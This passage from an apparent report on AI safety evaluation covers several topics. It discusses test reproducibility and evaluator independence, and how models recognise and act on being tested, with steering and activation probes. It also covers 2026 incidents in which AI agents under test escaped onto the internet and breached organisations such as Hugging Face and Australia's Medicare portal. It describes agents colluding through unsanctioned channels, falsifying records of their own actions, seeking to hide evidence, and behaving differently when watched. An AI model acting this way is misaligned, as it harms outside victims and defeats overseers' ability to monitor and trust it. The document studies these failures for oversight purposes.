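If two rankings of 11 models differ by two places for one model, by one place for two others, and match for the rest, the squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The rank correlation is then 1 − (6 × 6)/(11³ − 11) = 1 − 36/1,320, or 0.973.

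One of Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations is that everyday conversations may reveal tendencies that also matter when the stakes are high. For instance, a model that bluffs about a recipe might also deceive its supervisors. If so, outsiders could learn a lot about serious risks from ordinary data that is easy to collect.

The more cautious explanation is that both rankings mostly reflect general quality. Petri's overall score includes common faults such as making things up or complying too readily, and these could determine a model's rank even if Petri's scenarios are designed to test for rarer behavior. A company that trains its models carefully will probably reduce such faults everywhere. Petri's ranking would then be just as reproducible, but it would be weaker evidence of whether a model would undermine human oversight.

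The two measures could also agree because of the models' ages. Newer models generally did better on both, so the measures could rank models similarly even if they had little else in common. The Petri results come from a chart in Leike (2026), *Alignment is not solved*, an Anthropic researcher's post about how models have improved over time. Comparing only models from the same few months would show how much of the agreement is due to age.

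The cautious explanation seems more likely, because it relies only on the common faults that both probes count. Researchers could test it by separating Petri's scores for deception and for undermining oversight from the rest, and checking whether WildChat still predicts them. They could also train a model to behave well in ordinary chats and badly in high-stakes scenarios. Petri should rank that model much lower than WildChat does. If it doesn't, its overall score is missing the high-stakes misbehavior it was built to find.

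### Who builds the test, and who may publish it

Anthropic designed Petri and also sells models that Petri ranks. In Petri's first published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the best safety profile. Anthropic had tuned the judge's instructions for one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.1, which could have helped Claude. To limit such effects, Anthropic averaged the results across five models from three companies, each serving as both auditor and judge. The clearest sign of favouritism it reported was GPT-5's leniency towards OpenAI's models.

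Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said it did this so that people would see the results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute's red team also works on Petri. Anthropic no longer decides what changes, but the transfer doesn't by itself correct any slant in the seeds and dimensions Anthropic wrote. Meridian would have to check those.

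In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. A competitor has less reason to be lenient than the developer does, but two companies in the same business may overlook the same problems.

An outside evaluator avoids the developer's conflict of interest but usually needs the developer's help. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards, access to its unedited reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company, none of which an outsider with an ordinary account would have had. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR evaluated an earlier model,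 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same terms.

METR says it understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Nothing suggests that OpenAI has blocked a conclusion, but its right to do so makes the published record harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, three of them unfavourable, and developers block two of those three. The public sees eight reports, one of them unfavourable, so the rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. The missing reports would bias the record even if every published one were accurate, just as happens when harmed users don't complain.

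Refusing such terms would make an evaluator more independent but less informed. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported its model's misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A better arrangement would give evaluators that access, limit the developer's veto to trade secrets and security details, and have someone outside the company settle disputes about what qualifies.

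### Can people find and correct the bias?

The best defence of automated tests is that their bias is written down. Anyone can read Petri's seeds, disagree with them and run the audit again with different ones. The bias in human reports can't be examined this way, because some people never report what a chatbot told them. Researchers can estimate how many people stay silent, as they do by reviewing hospital records, but they can't recover what each person would have said.

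Petri's short history supports this defence. Slater and colleagues didn't need Anthropic's permission to show that a codebase can lower Petri's scores, and Gautam and colleagues could run Petri on models of their own choosing. By comparing the old and new transcripts, Anthropic found that its changes had hidden the bait. METR could calculate three time horizons from one set of runs because it had a record of what the model did in each, whereas pollsters can't find out how last year's respondents would have answered a better question.

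But researchers write down only some of the design. Anthropic advises people who write seeds to discard those that seem unlikely to produce an informative result, and suggests trying drafts on older models that misbehave more readily. This is sensible when time is short, but the final collection may contain too many of the problems that older models had, and readers can't see the discarded ideas. Slater and colleagues disclosed that they dropped behaviours such as resisting shutdown because these hardly ever occurred in early trials. Without that disclosure, a reader might have thought the three behaviours they kept were typical.

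Publishing a test also lets companies train for it. Petri's auditor writes new messages each time, so a company can't have its model memorise the answers, but it can train the model on scenarios similar to the published seeds. The score would then improve even if the model behaved no better in other situations. However, in an experiment on Anthropic's research blog, AI agents searched for ways to reduce faults such as deception, using existing safety tests to measure their progress, and the best method also improved the model's results on Petri. This suggests that the model really became safer, though only the best method is known to have passed this check, and Petri may share some assumptions with the other tests.

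Keeping the test secret prevents such training but also prevents outsiders from checking the result. If a company announces that its model passed 98% of a private test, outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard, whether the grader worked or whether the company tried several versions and reported the best one. They have to trust the company, much as they have to trust Meta's figures for harmful content.

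Test designers can reduce both problems by publishing the method and most of the scenarios while an independent group keeps the rest hidden. If a model fails 5% of the published scenarios and 15% of similar hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test, intentionally or not. After each round, the group could publish the hidden scenarios so that outsiders can check the results, and write new ones for the next round. This would cost more than reusing the same seeds. The developer would also still see the hidden scenarios if the group ran them through the developer's servers, unless the developer agreed not to keep the records.

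## What if the system recognises that it is being tested?

Hiding a test's scenarios stops a developer from training a model on them, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested, even in a scenario it has never seen. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently from how it would with a real user, the test has changed the behaviour it was meant to measure. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a parked police car, so an officer recording speeds from it will learn little about how fast people normally drive there, even with a perfect speed gun.

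### Why more tests don't help

Suppose a model helps with 1% of dangerous requests from real users but only 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, 1,000 test requests will produce about one harmful reply. Using 100,000 requests will produce about 100, which gives a much more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate but no better estimate of the 1% rate for real users.

A model that recognises only some tests will score somewhere in between:

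test result = share recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

If it recognises half of them, the result is 0.55%.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in real use. This makes the test hard to check. A known weight can reveal a faulty bathroom scale because the weight doesn't change when it is measured, but any conversation researchers write to check a test of a model is itself another test. Better grading doesn't solve this, because the result can still be wrong about real use even if the grader labels every reply correctly.

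The formula also shows that if the two rates are equal, the share of tests that the model recognises does not affect the result.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers need to distinguish three things: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether its reasoning mentions a test without prompting, and whether it behaves differently because it recognises the test. Only the change in behaviour biases the result directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

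Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2 in their June 2026 study of deployment simulation. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model's work.

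| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (secretly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
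| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

The classifier recognised between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each traditional test as tests. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. This explains why a maths competition, which has nothing to do with safety, is as easy to recognise as a test of scheming. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Deployment simulation avoids most of these cues because real users wrote the messages.

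The high figures for scheming can mislead because they pool 15 tests, and about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts come from one test, which concerns sabotage of safety evaluations. There, the model's reasoning mentioned a test 44% of the time and oversight 96% of the time. For the other 14 tests, the rates calculated from the published figures are about 2% and 11%. These are still roughly a hundred times the rates in real use, but the model usually mentioned neither in those tests.

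Williams and colleagues also used a monitor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the model's reasoning about oversight influenced its decisions. The average rating was about 50 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. This rating is closer to the third quantity, but the monitor only read the reasoning, so it couldn't establish what the model would have done if it hadn't reasoned about oversight.

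At least some newer models mention testing more often than earlier ones did. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports such mentions in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits for Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess an Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. People who see only summaries of a model's reasoning will miss some of these mentions. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of testing in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

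### How much does behaviour change?

The easiest way to vary awareness of being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten models. Each model faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt said that someone might monitor the answers rather than that nobody would. Most tests contain much weaker cues than an explicit statement about monitoring, so the gaps in ordinary testing may be smaller.

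Other researchers have found much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

The same cue can also push two models in opposite directions. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, one researcher's unreviewed project, the prompt said that safety researchers would review the reply. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. Claude may have treated the requests as authorised research, and qwen3-235B may have treated them as a test. The two changes average to a fall of only six points in refusals, so a study that averages over models can report a small effect even when each model's behaviour changes a lot.

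A second experiment in *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* used prompts that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had already labelled as tests or ordinary use, without adding a sentence to them. Six models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than the ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence that the models recognised the tests, because the test prompts may have contained more harmful requests.

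### When a model misjudges the purpose of a test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from the records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test.

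The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But the models often misjudged the test's purpose. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Ignoring an unexpected instruction is the right defence against that attack but a mistake when the warning is genuine. Models that guessed the correct purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed prompt injection.

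These percentages don't show that the wrong guess caused the failures, since the harder cases may also have been harder to interpret. So Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is approximate, because the test cases don't exactly match real cases and there were only six models.

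*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of following instructions than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. A single rate of test awareness combines these two cases, so it is a poor guide to how inaccurate a test result is.

Some models may misbehave because they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model trained to please people may produce the misbehaviour that researchers appear to be looking for. A test would then make the model look more dangerous than it is. Further training in sycophancy seemed to make models better at detecting signs of a test.

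### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also use a method called steering to vary a model's awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers are associated with particular ideas, such as a scenario being fake. To steer the model, researchers add or subtract one of these patterns while it writes.

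Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic used steering to reduce how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was in a test. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, when the researchers suppressed patterns related to fake or suspicious content, these mentions fell a lot and misaligned behaviour rose. This suggests that awareness of being tested had made the model look safer than it was.

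The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report of "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts (a model's standing instructions). Results on the other tests changed little. Anthropic suggests that real users might therefore get help with misuse more often than its tests indicate. Alternatively, it suggests, asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real conversations. If so, steering removed a working safeguard, and the original test result was about right.

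Testing the model on real or realistic requests, with and without steering, could help distinguish these explanations. If the model seldom considers whether an ordinary misuse request is a test, and steering hardly changes its replies to such requests, Anthropic's second explanation becomes less likely.

Researchers also disagree about how much awareness of being tested matters when a model mentions it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety* and *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff. Both could be right about different models and tests. A model may also act on awareness that it doesn't mention. Comparing replies that mention being tested with replies that don't would then show little difference, even if awareness had a large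 effect.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detected mention of testing. They trained coding models to use type hints, which are optional notes about the kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in real use. Type hints make a good marker because they are harmless and easy to count. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, one model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests than in real use, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often.

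However, *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* found that when similar models recognised a test, they nearly always said so, unless the prompt told them to answer without reasoning. All these models had special training, so neither experiment shows how common silent awareness is in released models. But Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model does not always put its awareness into words.

### How an activation probe works

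If the reasoning can leave out awareness, researchers might look for it in the model's internal activity instead. They do this with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads that activity. Heidari and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. They took 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated a real user ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other indicated an evaluator.
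2. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded its internal numbers at one layer, or stage of processing.
3. They subtracted the evaluator numbers from the real-user numbers and averaged the differences. This gave a direction that separates the two groups.
4. They scored new prompts by how far their numbers lay in that direction.

In a simplified example with two numbers per prompt, real-user prompts might average (3, 1) and evaluator prompts (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so the activation probe uses only that number. It would classify a new prompt at (2.8, 5) as real use and one at (1.2, 5) as a test.

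Heidari and colleagues tested whether an activation probe could tell tests from real use in six models, using questions from an honesty test as tests and chats from WildChat as real use. At each model's best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 on AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a probe scoring 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs the wrong way round. At several layers of the Olmo models, the probe did worse than guessing.

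The scores also correlated only weakly with whether the models' replies showed awareness of being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did at least as well. The correlation was low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no such awareness. Steering models along the direction used for the scores did make them mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with awareness.

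People chose all the labels. Heidari and colleagues labelled every WildChat prompt as real use, although some users of a free chatbot are testing it. They also used school maths problems as examples of tests, although pupils send such problems to chatbots too. The activation probe may therefore detect the style of an exam question as well as the model's recognition of a test.

### Detecting deception in unfamiliar cases

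Researchers also train activation probes to detect deception. They write a pair of contrasting instructions, such as one to answer honestly and one to lie, and label the resulting activity by the instruction that produced it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

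A single activation probe meant to detect all kinds of deception improved detection by only 0.032 on a scale like AUROC. Matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108, but those matches were chosen after the results were known. Someone monitoring a new model may not know which kind of lie to expect. Earlier activation probes had also raised false alarms on honest replies.

Good results on familiar examples can be misleading. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained activation probes that scored at least 0.998 on clean data but failed badly when the style of the text changed. Training them on more styles brought the average score back to about 0.98, even for styles not included in the training, but probes trained on deception in one domain still failed in others. A developer could fix a known weakness of this kind by adding examples, but only after someone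 has thought of the right ones.

Even an activation probe that detected deception perfectly wouldn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness. If a model is honest because it recognises a test, the probe will correctly find no deception, but the result will still mislead people about how the model behaves in real use. Researchers would have to run the probe on real conversations, or measure the awareness itself and its effect on the model's behaviour.

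Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The score was 6 or higher for 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

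cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection seems right. Two models could both score 43% when awareness makes one of them refuse a harmful request and the other ignore a genuine warning. Readers need the misbehaviour rate with and without awareness to know which way to adjust the result.

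### What evidence from real use adds

A complaint about a real conversation doesn't have this error, because nobody set the conversation up as a test. GPT-5.2 might mistake about one in 20 real conversations for a test, and it might behave differently in those. Real users would still experience that behaviour, so a record of real use should include it.

Any evidence from real use has this advantage, including results from automated graders run on real conversations after a release.

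Comparing test results with behaviour in real use can also show how inaccurate a test is. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the difference. The company would have to keep measuring it because, Infobae reports, OpenAI has warned that a test can seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. Tracking also works only for behaviour common enough to appear both in tests and in real use.

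Human reports arrive only after someone has been harmed, however. If each harmed person has a 5% chance of reporting it, an average of 20 people will have been harmed by the time the first report arrives, no matter how rare the harm is. Raising the reporting rate to 20% would cut that to five. If a failure could hurt thousands of people at once, even the first report would come too late, so evaluators still have to rely on tests that the model may recognise.

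## What did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

Evaluators test AI systems so that they don't have to wait for harm in real use, but in 2026 some of the tests caused harm. Agents that companies were testing or training got onto the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. The companies had recorded what the agents did, often including their reasoning, so these cases are much better documented than most harms from chatbots, although some of the records went unread for months.

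### Who noticed first

The table measures each delay from the end of the event to the date it became public. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

| Event | Date (2026) | Who first noticed | By what means | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Victim | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days |
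| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Later log review | Government told 10 September; public by 24 September | 84 days; up to 98 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April to July | Anthropic | Later log review | 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Agents in an AISI test target people and organisations online | 25–28 July | AISI | Monitor | 4 August | 7 days |
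| Meta agent reaches an outside organisation | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | 5 August | Unverified |
| Google test | May | Unverified | Unverified | About 19 September, after a press report | About 4 months |
| Trajectory Labs' agents probe the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation | 20 October | Epoch AI | Victim | By 16 November | Up to 27 days |

The evidence on Meta and Google is limited. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among three companies that disclosed such escapes, but how Meta or Google detected them remains unverified.

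Delays were shortest in the Hugging Face and AISI cases, where somebody caught the agents during the activity or soon after. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the companies found the breaches only later, by reviewing old records. The table can include only break-ins that became public, so the typical delay for all break-ins is probably longer.

### Why Hugging Face couldn't name its attacker

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack, without knowing who was responsible, before announcing it on 16 July. The company knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but not which company's model it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

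OpenAI's own transcripts recorded the attack, including its target, so anyone who had read the right ones could have named the attacker on the first day. The company had also had earlier warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
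- On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. While investigating another internal alert, from 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and this match connected the two investigations.

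Other targets had the same difficulty. Epoch AI noticed the agents on its website but couldn't confirm which model they ran on, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs, which ran the experiment, said it was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Victims can often report the damage, but only the agent's operator has the transcript that explains it.

OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of accidentally impossible tests, a very persistent model, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. It adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company "missed and failed to act on". Hindsight makes alerts look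 clearer than they were, and the 27 June alert may have looked like a noisy test at the time. This explanation is less convincing for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

After the attack, OpenAI ran the monitoring system from its commercial products on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So the company had a tool that could probably have caught the attack but wasn't using it on these tests. The check covered runs that OpenAI already knew were bad, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary tests.

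An alert also has to lead to the agent being stopped. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's account of another escape, on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened.

### How the Medicare breach took 84 days to reach the government

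On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister released them in November at a senator's request.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. News reports had appeared by 24 September, including Health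 Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

The 98 days from the breach to those reports divide into three periods:

55 days before OpenAI documented it + 29 days before it told the agency + 14 days before the public knew = 98 days

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. The other 43 days came from people deciding whom to tell and when, or not seeing a message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without raising the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia.

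Unlike Cruise's first reports on its 2023 crash, OpenAI's email included the central facts. But it presented them as a "security vulnerability", and the agency initially handled it as one. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called the response inadequate. He said employees had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His explanation is plausible, and something similar happened to Allan Brooks, whose complaint to OpenAI stayed with support staff. In both cases, somebody reported a serious problem to people who weren't in a position to deal with it.

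How OpenAI reported the breach may also have affected the police response. Australia's federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time and notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. As evidence, he said the company had told the New South Wales state government about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is only one example, chosen by the company.

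### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* adds that the incidents came from six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

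Anthropic published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Some of the breaches dated back to April, so the company could have found them months earlier if it had looked.

The company says that it and a testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other and left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The misunderstanding would also help explain why nobody was watching for break-ins, since people who believe a test is offline have little reason to check whether the model has attacked anyone.

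At the October hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said the company had also searched hundreds of millions of records for break-ins at Australian government sites and found none. That result is reassuring only if the search would have found a break-in. A search that detects half of all break-ins would have a 25% chance of missing two independent ones. OpenAI says hindsight has made it better at finding behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack, which implies that its earlier searches could have missed some. Outsiders can't test either company's search without access to the records.

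### How METR read 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records of the Hugging Face attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

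No witness could have supplied this account from the transcripts, which even included evidence of the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators, working from their own records, believed that the agents were looking for test solutions. But METR could read the agents' reasoning, and it concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

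Three people couldn't have read all the transcripts. If each were 750,000 words long, which is probably an underestimate for most of them, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and spot-checked the results. It calls these agents "often-unreliable" and says they made errors that METR took some time to notice.

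GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that its summaries may have been too charitable. METR didn't catch it lying but can't rule that out. Having an unrelated model read a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find. A log is usually more reliable than someone's memory because nobody recorded in it has a reason to falsify it, but here the agents had one.

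OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates, supplied the data and had the right to remove non-public information. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

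The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how OpenAI had handled the warnings or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. So the public account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, still comes mostly from OpenAI. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that investigators should have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Such an investigation would give better evidence on detection, where the company has the most to lose.

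### What AISI's 122 runs add

On 28 July, during a routine comparison of two sets of hacking exercises, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

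A list of incidents would record this as one event, or perhaps 19. It wouldn't include the 112 runs in which nothing of the kind happened, and without those there is no rate. With them, we can calculate that 8.2% of runs involved an unsanctioned action, and compare the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
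| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The 122 runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind. Nine runs of Mythos 5 are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to misbehave would be. Even if the runs had been independent, chance alone would put the overall rate anywhere between about 4.5% and 14%.

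The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was to hack something, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made this appear impossible by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. None of these conditions are present when a customer asks an agent to book a flight. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

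Measured rates depend heavily on the test conditions and on what is counted. Anthropic's review found that six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000, gained unauthorised access to an organisation. That is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate, although both included Mythos 5. AISI also counted failed attempts, and Anthropic's 141,006 runs probably include many tests that gave the model less reason to look for a way out.

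AISI says its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour.

### How many cases never became public

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. Nobody has tested the claim in court, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it successfully attacked anyone. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it neglected safety and says that every major developer faces these risks, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

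Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These presumably include many minor events, so dividing 27 by that number wouldn't give a meaningful reporting rate. A meaningful rate would require the same definition of an incident for public and private cases.

Incident databases record even the public cases inconsistently. The AI Incident Database dates its entry on the Medicare breach, listed under *Government of Australia*, to 18 June, when the breach happened. The OECD's monitor has two entries on Anthropic's breaches, one from July, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and one from September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both concern the same three organisations, so the second entry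 is further news about the same breaches.

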